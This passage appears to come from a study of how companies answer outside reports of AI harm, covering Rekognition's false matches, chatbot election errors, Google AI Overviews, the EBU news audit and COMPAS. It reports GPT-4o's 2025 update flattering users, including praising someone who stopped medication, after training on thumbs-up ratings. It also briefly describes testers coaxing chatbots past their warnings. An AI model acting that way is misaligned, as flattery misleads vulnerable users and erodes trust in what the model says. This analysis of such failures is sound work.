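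Both studies depend on press coverage, so they miss incidents that no journalist noticed and repairs that companies made quietly. They support only the conclusion that reporters record companies talking about a harm several times as often as they record companies repairing it. They can't show whether the companies' statements were justified, because that requires examining the objections themselves.

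### The wrong settings: Amazon and the ACLU

Companies often reply that the tester used the wrong settings or the wrong version of the product. This objection invalidates the finding only if nobody uses the system that way; otherwise, the finding still applies to the people who do. To decide, someone has to find out which settings real users have and repeat the test with those.

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, tested Rekognition, a face-recognition service that Amazon was selling to police. Snow (2018) reported the result in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. The test compared photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 public arrest photographs and cost $12.33, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots*. The ACLU of Northern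 California said that the testers had used the default settings. John Lewis, one of the misidentified members, and another congressman demanded a meeting with Amazon's chief executive, the ACLU announced.

Rekognition scores how similar two faces are and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold, which was 80% by default and which the customer can change. A score of 80% doesn't mean that a match has an 80% chance of being right. All 28 of these matches were wrong, though each scored at least 80%.

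Amazon objected to the threshold. A spokesperson wrote that 80% was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but that the company guided police to use at least 95%, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). Matt Wood, who managed AI at Amazon's cloud business, recommended 99% for uses that need highly accurate matches, in an AWS blog post reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). Neither recommendation matched the default setting for new customers.

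Amazon also ran a test. With the threshold at 99% and more than 30 times as many faces to compare, Rekognition misidentified no members of Congress, as Biometric Update reported. The larger collection makes this result more impressive, because every extra face is another chance of a false match. At the default setting, 5.2% of members had a false match among 25,000 faces. If each further batch of 25,000 carried the same risk, the share with at least one false match in a collection 30 times as large would be

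1 − (1 − 0.052)³⁰ ≈ 80%,

or more than 400 of the 535. The two collections held different photographs, so this is only a rough guide, but the threshold clearly made a great difference. Zero errors in 535 searches is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or six people in every thousand.

Amazon's test therefore refutes the claim that Rekognition would falsely match one person in 20 whatever settings the police used, but not the ACLU's finding, which concerned the default setting. A complete test would run the same photographs at thresholds of 80%, 95% and 99% and count both false and missed matches. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones, so an officer looking for a suspect has a reason to lower it.

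In January 2019 the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early user of Amazon's tool, told Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a threshold. Amazon responded that police could use the tool responsibly without the 99% threshold. This considerably weakened Amazon's original objection, because it had faulted the ACLU for ignoring a recommendation that it didn't expect its own customers to follow.

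Wood had made a better argument in the original reply, that customers used Rekognition almost exclusively to narrow the options for a person to review. If an officer rejects a false match, nobody gets arrested because of it. On this argument, the ACLU had measured the tool's errors but not the harm they cause. Measuring the harm would require showing officers sets of possible matches, some without the right person, and counting how often they picked somebody anyway.

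### The wrong interface: chatbots and voting rules

Eight years later a similar dispute arose over chatbots. Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, commissioned a study of seven AI products before the November 2026 midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises the results up to October. In that month's sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics, such as deadlines and registration, were wrong or outdated. Some of these mistakes were minor, but 5.9% of answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

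Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If each product answered the same number of voting questions, the other four were wrong about 7% of the time on average.

For *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), NPR asked the companies about the findings. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test had used its developer interface, which programmers use to build Claude into their own products. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the web version.

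Meta had made the same objection more bluntly in 2024, when journalists and researchers put 26 voting questions to five models through developer interfaces. Panels that included election officials judged about half of the 130 answers inaccurate. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024) quotes a Meta spokesperson who called the analysis "meaningless" because the public would use a different product, Meta AI. The company had put the same questions to Meta AI, and most of the answers sent people to official sources. This was useful evidence, but the spokesperson gave no error rate, and many of the answers may not have sent people to official sources.

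The testers had already acknowledged that the public chatbots might do better or worse. They defended their method by arguing that other companies build apps on these interfaces, so voters may use the underlying models without knowing it. Meta's objection was therefore valid against any claim about Meta AI, but not against a claim about products built on its model, Llama 2. Meta gave the makers of those products little help, and its guide to responsible use did not mention elections.

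Anthropic's objection in 2026 was plausible because a chatbot without web search has to rely on what it learned in training, which may predate the current rules, and developers have to turn Claude's search on. In its own test, reported earlier in 2026, Anthropic asked more than 600 versions of questions about the midterms, and two of its models searched the web on 92% and 95% of them. If the nonprofit's testers had search switched off, Claude's answers would have been more out of date than the ones ordinary users saw. The study also collected the sources each product cited, which can help check this quickly, since wrong answers that cite current web pages can't be due to a missing search.

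Anthropic told NPR only that safeguards may have been inactive. To show that this caused the errors, someone would have to ask the same questions on the same days through the developer interface and on the web, then have people grade the answers without knowing which were which. The nonprofit also needs numbers to support its reply, because small samples can make different products look alike. If Claude gave 17 wrong answers to 50 questions through the developer interface and 10 to the same number on the web, the difference could easily be chance, but it could also mean that the safeguards prevent about two errors in five.

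Even if Anthropic is right, its objection applies only to Claude. Excluding Claude would lower the overall error rate from 13.9% to about 11%, assuming again that every product answered the same number of questions. The objection also doesn't apply to voters who use an app that another company has built on Claude without the safeguards.

A tester can avoid the dispute by using the public product from the start. States United's *AI and Elections* describes a 2026 test that did this with the free version of ChatGPT and Google's AI products. But collecting answers from web pages is slow, which makes it hard to match the 151,872 answers that Innovating for the Public Good gathered. A sensible compromise is to collect most answers by program, check a random few hundred on the public website, and publish both error rates.

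Nix (2026) reported in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* on a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. That is more than twice the nonprofit's 13.9%, but an incomplete answer isn't necessarily wrong. A company that cites the lower figure to discredit the higher one, or a critic who does the reverse, would be comparing different measurements.

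### Unusual questions

Another common reply is that real users don't ask what the tester asked. If the tester chose questions because they produced bad answers, this defeats a claim about how common bad answers are, but not a claim that a particular question is dangerous. A question that seems odd to the company may be routine for somebody. Ruth, the invented kidney patient, asked an ordinary question about a painkiller for a bad back.

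Innovating for the Public Good anticipated this objection by taking its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which reflect what people search for. This is better than making questions up, though people may write more to a chatbot than to a search engine, and may mention where they live or whether they have registered to vote. The study also included questions based on attacks against Democratic candidates in ten close races. The nonprofit's choice of questions therefore affects the overall figure, 5.1% of answers with a clear factual error, but not the figure for voting logistics.

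A company that calls an outsider's test questions unrepresentative can settle the point by sampling its own records. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of American conversations on the company's consumer app were specifically about elections or voting. At that rate, 200,000 American conversations would contain about 1,000 on the subject. If staff graded the answers in those, they could measure an error rate of one in three to within about 3 percentage points. A company that has the means to do this but only complains about the outsider's questions has skipped the more useful work of measuring how often its model gets real users' questions wrong.

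### Old versions

Companies also point out that they have changed the system since the test. Google told Proof News that it had updated Gemini, and a few weeks after the testers asked their questions, Anthropic began a trial of a pop-up that sent voters to a nonpartisan website. Before the 2026 midterms, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT would show American users voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit, when they asked about registration or polling places. A test run before that change would be a poor guide to ChatGPT's answers afterward.

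After an update, a claim about how the system behaves today may no longer be true, but the update doesn't change how the system behaved last month, when Ruth took the ibuprofen. To show that the update fixed the problem, the finder or the company has to run the saved questions again on the new version and report the count.

A small improvement after an update may be due to chance. Suppose a chatbot gave a bad answer in 14 of 100 tries before an update and 8 of 100 after it. Even if the update had changed nothing, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about one time in six. If the count fell to zero, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, although the failure rate could still be up to about 3%. Testing both versions on the same day is better because it rules out other changes in between. Outsiders usually can't do this because the old version is no longer in the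 public product, but the company often can.

### Provoked answers

One objection is that the tester coaxed the chatbot into a bad answer by pressing it, asking it to play a part or telling it to ignore its warnings. Google blamed some of the strange answers in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on nonsensical searches that people had made to produce errors. If the behaviour appears only after deliberate coaxing, this objection defeats the claim that ordinary users are at risk.

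If the claim is that the safeguards are easy to get round, the objection to coaxing fails, because coaxing is how that claim is tested. Someone who is frightened or deluded may also press a chatbot for agreement for hours without meaning to test anything, as the Reddit commenter did who later recognised their own leading questions. We can't infer from a tester's motive how many other people would write the same messages for different reasons.

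A second tester can usually settle whether coaxing caused a harmful answer by rerunning the full conversation and removing the coaxing one step at a time. If Tom, the independent researcher, gets dangerous advice in 30 of 50 conversations after telling the pharmacy's chatbot to skip its warnings, and in one of 50 when he asks plainly, he has shown that a safeguard is weak, but not that the chatbot misleads most customers.

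### Nothing to compare with

A company may object that a finding has no baseline. An error rate of 14% is hard to judge without knowing how often people and old web pages also get voting rules wrong. The objection is decisive when the claim is a comparison, such as that a chatbot misinforms voters more often than a search engine does, and nobody has tested the search engine. Northpointe, which makes a tool for predicting reoffending, used a related argument when it accused ProPublica of overlooking different base rates among Black and white defendants.

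A tester doesn't need a baseline to claim that a chatbot gives wrong deadlines and that some voters could miss an election because of them. The company could prevent those errors whether or not other sources make more. To compare the chatbot with the realistic alternatives, which for voting are a search engine and the local election office, a tester would ask all of them the same questions and grade the answers blind.

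The ACLU included a baseline for one of its claims about Rekognition. People of colour accounted for nearly 40% of the false matches but made up about 20% of Congress. If the tool had been equally likely to misidentify every member, 28 false matches would include 11 or more people of colour only about 1.5% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence of a disparity at the default setting. Amazon's test at the 99% setting produced no false matches, so it couldn't show whether the rare errors at that setting would have the same disparity.

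### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI accepted an outside finding within days, although its own test results had suggested otherwise. It published two accounts of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the chatbot had become absurdly flattering. They posted screenshots in which it praised bad ideas and, in one widely shared case, congratulated someone who wrote that they had stopped taking their medication. In its second account of the problem, OpenAI said the model had also been validating doubts, fuelling anger, encouraging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

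OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update looked good before release, and in a small trial, users who had the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were about its tone, and nobody explicitly raised flattery. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that measured it. The company trusted the favourable results over the testers' unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

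The trial was an especially poor check for this fault, because people tend to like flattery. The update had the same weakness, because OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that previously held flattery in check. Users' approval was therefore partly a symptom of the problem, and a larger trial of the same kind would have measured that approval more precisely without measuring the flattery.

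By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday, four days after the release began, it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI could have raised every objection discussed above that weekend. The screenshots were not a random sample. Some users were surely provoking the model for fun, few had recorded their settings, and nobody outside the company could say how often the behaviour occurred or properly compare the new version with the old one. OpenAI could also have published its trial as proof that people preferred the new model. All of this would have been true, but readers who accepted it would have dismissed a correct report.

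OpenAI responded quickly for reasons that other people who find harms can't count on. The change affected ChatGPT's general manner, so a great many people could notice it at once and test it themselves. OpenAI had a previous version ready to restore. Its published rules for its models also already prohibited flattering users, so nobody had to argue about whether flattery was a fault. The bugs that made Claude worse later that year affected only some requests, and users complained for weeks before Anthropic explained the problem. A harm to kidney patients would be even harder to detect from a weekend of public complaints.

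OpenAI said it would in future treat behaviour problems as a reason to stop a release, even without a clear measurement, and would add tests for flattery. It also admitted that it should have announced the update, which it had expected to be subtle. Users who don't know that a system has changed have difficulty explaining their complaints. The accounts are unusually frank, but they come from the company alone and include neither the trial's figures nor the number of people who acted on bad advice during those days.

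### Telling a rebuttal from a deflection

A substantive rebuttal addresses the finder's claim and supplies evidence that could have come out differently. Amazon's test at a 99% confidence threshold qualifies because Rekognition might have failed it, though the test addressed a narrower question than the ACLU's. Xiao and colleagues describe a case in which Tesla also offered evidence, releasing a car's logs to support its argument that the driver, not the automated system, had caused a crash. Logs can be decisive, but a company choosing which to release may leave out those that hurt its case, so someone independent should see the rest.

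A deflection gives readers nothing to check. Some are obvious, as when xAI answered reporters' questions about sexualised images from its chatbot Grok with an automatic message that read "Legacy Media Lies". More often, a company mentions a possible flaw in the test and says nothing more, or it announces a review and never fully reports the outcome, as Figma did after users suspected one of its AI features of copying existing designs. A company can reasonably raise a possible flaw on the first day, before anyone has had time to investigate. If it has the logs and still offers only the possibility a month later, readers can fairly give the objection less weight.

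Two invented replies to Ruth show the difference. In one, the pharmacy chain writes that it takes safety seriously, that its chatbot is no substitute for a doctor, and that millions of customers use it happily. These statements may all be true, but none of them is about what the chatbot told her.

In the other, the pharmacy reports that it has found Ruth's conversation, in which she never mentioned her kidneys. Staff have asked the same version of the chatbot her question 500 times, and it recommended ibuprofen 61 times without asking about other illnesses. When they added that the customer had kidney disease, it recommended ibuprofen in none of 500 tries. This reply contradicts any claim that the chatbot routinely recommends ibuprofen to people who say they have kidney disease. It also confirms Ruth's account of the answer she got and suggests a fix, which is to have the chatbot ask about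 kidney disease before it recommends a painkiller.

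## How newsrooms check and amplify reports of AI harm

Companies often answer a complaint about an AI system only after a journalist asks them to. News coverage also brings a finding to people who would never read a forum or a preprint, and many of them will assume the reporter has checked it.

Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into four stages: identifying a harm to investigate, stating the standard the system should meet, testing the system, and taking the result to people who can act on it. Newsrooms get tips from readers and have a large audience, so they are well placed to find harms and publicise them. They vary much more in how well they set a standard and test against it.

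### Checking a tip

Suppose Ruth, a kidney patient, sends Marta, a journalist, a screenshot of a chatbot recommending ibuprofen. Marta should first ask for the whole conversation, preferably as a link to the company's own site. A link is much harder to fake than a screenshot, because anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser and then take a picture of the screen.

Marta then has to repeat the question and record the conditions. The newsletter Indicator did this in May 2024, when the AI Overviews above Google's search results were in the news for absurd answers. To get beyond one-off errors, its writer tried a series of searches that a teenage boy might make about "looksmaxxing", beauty practices ranging from basic hygiene to steroids and surgery. One search asked how a 16-year-old should practise "mewing", a tongue posture that supposedly sharpens the jaw, and Google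 recommended 20 to 30 minutes a day. In a short footnote that another tester could work from, the writer gives the date, the browser and the type of phone, and says that some results had not come up again on the morning of publication.

Few reporters can judge medical answers themselves. Indicator showed its results to David Scales, a physician and sociologist at Weill Cornell Medicine, who thought mewing was probably low-risk but had hardly any research behind it. He was more concerned about how an AI should advise people when the science is uncertain. Marta would need a kidney doctor to judge the answers. She should mix good answers with bad ones and not say which ones she suspects, because a specialist who sees only suspicious answers may expect to find fault.

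Marta needs the discharge letter, perhaps the receipt for the ibuprofen, and someone who saw Ruth that week, because testing the chatbot can't show that Ruth went to hospital. The dates should also place the chat before the purchase and the purchase before the illness.

Before publishing, Marta should send the pharmacy the exact question, answer and time, so that staff can look for the conversation in their logs. The reply may expose a flaw in her test. In May 2024 the technology publication Rest of World reported that it had sent 15 AI-generated videos and photos to fact-checking tip lines in India and that most of the tip lines had not responded. The fact-checkers who ran the tip lines said several of the requests had broken spam rules. If so, the test had partly measured spam filters. Rest of World retracted the story because it "did not meet our editorial standards for accuracy and journalistic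 integrity". By then Indicator had summarised it and Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* had listed it among the week's news. Indicator crossed out its summary and added a note.

Publishing the questions and answers lets another newsroom repeat the test. In 2026 Futurism reported that Google's AI Overviews were presenting creatures from SCP, a collection of horror fiction written by fans, as real. Digital Trends retried the searches and found that some answers now labelled the creatures as fictional. TNW (2026) suggested that Google might have quietly fixed part of the problem. The change could also be due to chance, because the same search can produce different summaries.

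### Real and faked answers in May 2024

Google launched AI Overviews in the United States on 14 May 2024. About a week later, social media was full of screenshots in which the feature told people to put glue on pizza or eat a rock a day. Many were real, but Google (2024) complained of "a very large number of faked screenshots", and Platformer agreed that many of the most viral ones were fake.

Reporters could confirm some answers by searching for themselves. Platformer's writer got the advice to eat one to three rocks a day, but found that Google had stopped giving it by the time of publication. The advice came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Google explained that a geological software company had republished the joke on its website, and that there was little else online about how many rocks to eat.

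Tracing an answer to its source could also explain how a mistake arose. Fortune (2024) looked into a claim from Google's AI that several American presidents had graduated from the University of Wisconsin-Madison long after they died. Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845, had supposedly graduated in 2005. The university had published a list of graduates who shared presidents' names, and Google's AI had failed to distinguish them from the presidents.

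Failing to reproduce an AI answer in Google search was weak evidence that a screenshot of it was fake. Google encouraged people who saw the screenshots to try the searches themselves, but GZERO Media cited a report in The Verge that Google was removing embarrassing answers by hand after users posted them. A reporter who searched a day later would find nothing whether the answer was fake or Google had just removed it. Search summaries also leave users no chat log to share, so outsiders had little to examine except the picture, while Google had the records that could show whether it was real.

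In the most alarming screenshot, a reply to the search "I'm feeling depressed" suggested jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge. Quartz reported this as a real answer, along with the ones about glue and rocks, and attributed them to The Onion and Reddit commenters. Live Science's *Google's AI tells users to add glue to their pizza, eat rocks* was a little more cautious, saying that the AI "appeared to suggest" jumping. On 30 May Google said that the dangerous answers about depression, smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars had never appeared. Google had an obvious interest in denying them, but its denial is more credible because it admitted in the same post that the rock and glue answers were real.

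The false story probably got past reporters because it resembled the true ones. They had confirmed that Google was repeating Reddit jokes as advice, so another dark joke seemed plausible. Its supposed origin also made it look as though someone had traced it. Platformer argued that the fakes hardly seemed to matter because Google's real answers had made nearly any screenshot believable. That is a fair criticism of Google, but readers who want to know whether Google told suicidal people to jump need to know that this screenshot was fake.

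The correction spread unevenly. Android Authority reported Google's claims of fakery but, in the same article, repeated the bridge answer as an example of what had gone wrong. Quartz covered Google's denial but still described the answer as something AI Overviews had suggested. The fact-checking site Snopes published an article on the depression search on 29 May. In Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2024), an X user was still linking to that article in September to warn that a circulating image was doctored.

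Google's claim that the real errors were rare was less convincing. It pointed out that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, which anyone could check on Google Trends. But Platformer replied that people ordinarily ask about the religion of presidents or how to keep cheese on a pizza, and Google had got those wrong too. Google also reported finding content policy violations on fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an AI Overview. That figure covers harmful or obscene summaries but not ordinary mistakes, and it counts each distinct query once, however many people type it.

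The complaints led Google to announce more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions, less use of satire and forum posts, and tighter limits on health summaries. Google also began to show AI Overviews less often, as Fortune (2024) reported in June.

### The health answers of January 2026

On 2 January 2026 the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews were giving misleading medical advice. The newspaper asked experts to judge the answers after health groups, charities and professionals raised concerns, according to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm With Misleading Health Advice*. One answer advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Experts called this "really dangerous" because it was the opposite of the right advice and could make patients less able to tolerate chemotherapy. Another gave normal ranges for liver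 blood tests without allowing for differences such as sex and ethnicity, so someone seriously ill might think they were well.

The Guardian's case was stronger than most of the screenshots from 2024. People with these illnesses plausibly make such searches, so Google could not easily dismiss them as stunts. Specialists had also explained what was wrong with each answer and whom it could hurt. But the examples don't show how often AI Overviews are wrong about health, and the specialists' warnings don't establish that any patient was injured.

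Google had described the summaries as helpful and reliable. *Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds “dangerous” flaws* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Google removed some of them on 11 January, including the one for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". Primetel's *Google retreats on AI health summaries following accuracy alarm* adds that slightly reworded searches still produced the disputed answers for some time. If so, Google at first removed the newspaper's examples without fixing the fault behind them. In 2024 it had promised broad improvements beyond fixing "queries one by one".

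The Guardian later examined Google's assurance that AI Overviews tell people when to seek expert advice. Gregory, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, reported that the warnings did not appear when users first saw medical advice, and that when they did appear, they were below the summary in smaller, lighter type. Google did not deny this, according to the Irish Examiner's article of the same title. Anyone can check such a claim by looking at the page, without medical knowledge.

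### Broadcasters test four assistants

Newsrooms can also measure AI error rates themselves. One of the largest attempts is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages.

The organisers chose 30 questions that audiences had searched for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", rather than questions meant to trip up the assistants. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put all 30 to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, starting a new chat every time. Finland's Yle did so in two languages, which made 23 sets of answers and a possible total of 2,760. The organisers had 2,709 answers after removing refusals, failed attempts and ungraded answers.

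The broadcasters' 271 journalists graded the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it added a slant missing from the source. A problem counted as significant if it materially affected one of these, as an error that could mislead the reader would. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

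| Assistant | Answers graded | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 675 | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 675 | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 678 | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 681 | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raised the average considerably, and the other three assistants had a combined rate of about 34%. The 45% includes answers with sourcing or context problems as well as inaccurate ones, so it isn't the share of answers that were wrong. Significant inaccuracies affected 20% of answers, and a lack of context affected 14%. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included answers that cited no source or one that didn't support the claim. Some of those answers may have been correct.

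One answer had several of these faults. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio sketch as news and linked the quotation to a Telegraph video that contained none of it. Another Google product had also treated satire as fact a year earlier, in its answer about rocks.

The test conditions differed from normal use. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their sites unblocked them for the test. Most people don't ask for a particular broadcaster's material, so the sourcing figure may not apply to the answers they get.

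The graders also had a stake in the result, because their employers worry about losing audiences to AI assistants and want more control over how these products use their work. Hiding the assistants' names kept graders from favouring one company, but it couldn't stop them from being strict with all four. Each broadcaster's project team rechecked every significant problem its graders marked, which would catch exaggerated complaints more reliably than missed errors.

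The result is also less general than the large number of answers suggests, because they all came from the same 30 questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had significant problems, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. A different set of 30 questions could have produced a noticeably different overall result.

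A BBC study published in February 2025 found significant problems in 51% of AI assistants' answers. In the BBC's share of the newer international study, the figure was 37%. But the international team had to choose its questions further in advance, so it included fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from easier questions.

By the time the results came out on 21 October 2025, ChatGPT's default model had changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Nine months later, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on an EBU event in Geneva, still gave the October figures. Those figures describe products from mid-2025, and anyone who quotes them about today's assistants should say so.

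NPR, one of the 22 broadcasters, ran a different test in 2026 with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. For example, after Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv and pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and were less likely than the search engines to spread them uncritically. Huo (2026) reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* that AI summaries above search results did worse.

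This test can't be used to update the 45% figure, because it measured resistance to propaganda, not the quality of everyday news answers. Unlike the EBU study, it compared chatbots with search engines. But 30 questions are too few to rank individual products precisely. If a chatbot failed three of them, its true failure rate on similar questions could be from about 3% to 26%.

### Which harms become news

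The AI Overviews answer that suggested putting glue on pizza drew more attention than any other in May 2024, although few people were likely to try it. Indicator was more worried by answers that misidentified poisonous mushrooms or gave the wrong treatment for a rattlesnake bite. Willison wrote in *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search* that he had heard AI companies call bugs "screenshot attacks" when their biggest risk is an embarrassing screenshot. A company that fears such screenshots may fix a ridiculous answer before a more dangerous but duller one.

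Tragic cases get coverage because they are easier to report. If a chatbot encouraged a user's delusion, the family may be willing to talk and may have a transcript that a reporter can quote. If a chatbot gives thousands of patients slightly worse advice, they may all be unaware of it and have no reason to contact a reporter. Reporters can find such harms only by collecting data, as ProPublica did with the COMPAS scores that courts use to predict reoffending.

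The number of stories can therefore be a very poor guide to the number of people harmed. Suppose that in one year chatbots cause 20 dramatic poisonings and lead 20,000 people to skip a blood test they need. If newspapers cover half of the poisonings and one in 10,000 of the missed tests, they will run ten stories about poisonings and two about blood tests, although the missed tests are a thousand times as common. Incident databases that rely on news will have the same imbalance. The OECD's AI incident monitor, for example, lists the Guardian's findings in *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), with a summary written by AI.

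Newsrooms also consider novelty, so they will cover the first search engine to recommend eating rocks but may not cover the tenth wrong answer about liver tests. Coverage can fall because the company has fixed a fault or because editors have lost interest in it.

A newspaper can make a statistical harm more vivid by describing a person it affected. In the spring of 2026, the New York Times published an analysis of Google's AI Overviews that it had requested from Oumi, an AI start-up. Oumi had tested them with SimpleQA, a widely used set of factual questions, in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the model, according to beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*. The newer version was right 91% of the time, Fast Company Middle East reported. The Times article, which the Miami Herald reprinted, describes a man who searched for news of the wrestler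 Hulk Hogan's death. Google displayed a summary saying there were no credible reports of it, directly above a Daily Mail headline about the death.

The article also estimated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would mean about 51 million wrong answers. This assumes that every search produces an AI Overview, but *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) points out that many do not. If only a quarter did, the figure would be about 13 million. The calculation also assumes that Google is wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA's questions, which were not chosen to represent what people type into Google.

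## The COMPAS dispute: what re-analysis by others can settle

When a newsroom publishes its data, critics can check its work record by record. ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, published the data behind its 2016 study of COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Northpointe, the company that sold the tool, and many academics examined the same records. They reproduced the main figures, and one of them eventually found a mistake that the others had missed, but they still disagreed about whether the tool was biased.

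### From court records to a claim of bias

Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters chose the county partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. Through a records request, they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, downloaded about 80,000 criminal records and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They checked a random sample of 400 matches and found that 3.75% were wrong.

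COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the tool labels 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The reporters combined medium and high into one "higher risk" group because, according to Northpointe's user guide, supervision agencies are more interested in both than in low scores. They counted people as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, the period also used in the guide, but they didn't count traffic tickets. After removing people with less than two years of information, they had 7,214 defendants, of whom 6,150 were Black or white.

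| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488) as higher risk. These are its false positive rates. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. These are its false negative rates.

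Positive predictive value is the share of people rated higher risk who went on to reoffend. It was similar for Black defendants (63%) and white defendants (59%).

ProPublica's main article, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), described the software in its headline as "biased against blacks". ProPublica put its data and calculations online, including the predictive values that its critics soon cited. Northpointe disputed the analysis but declined to share its own calculations, which it considered proprietary, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*.

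### The case for the tool

Northpointe replied with a 37-page critique. Its main argument was that a judge sees a score without knowing what the defendant will do next, so a given score should mean the same thing for every defendant. COMPAS did well by that standard, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants it rated higher-risk reoffended. The company accused ProPublica of neglecting the groups' different base rates of reoffending, which were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Northpointe argued that an unbiased tool would produce different error rates for two such groups.

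Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three researchers with no stake in selling COMPAS, reached a similar conclusion in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They thanked the reporters for sharing their data but called the study "poorly executed". They tested whether Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to be re-arrested. Among defendants rated high risk, 75% of Black and 73% of white defendants were re-arrested. The figures were 56% and 53% for medium risk, and 35% and 29% for low risk. After the researchers controlled for score, age and sex, race did not improve the prediction by a statistically significant amount. A randomly chosen defendant who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who didn't 70% of the time among Black defendants and 69% of the time among white defendants.

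Flores and colleagues worried that a false alarm might lead courts to abandon tools like COMPAS for something worse. They argued that decades of research had shown such tools to predict better than professional judgement alone. They also objected that ProPublica had treated a borderline result as evidence of a racial difference. The result had missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in a sample of more than 10,000 people, which is large enough for even trivial differences to reach it.

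Another objection was that Northpointe had designed these scores for people on probation or parole, while ProPublica had studied people awaiting trial. This objection has the same limit as Amazon's complaint that the ACLU had tested face recognition at the wrong setting. Broward County gave the scores to defendants awaiting trial, so the study describes the tool as the county used it. Flores and colleagues tested for bias on the same defendants, so if the sample was unsuitable, their test could not rule bias out.

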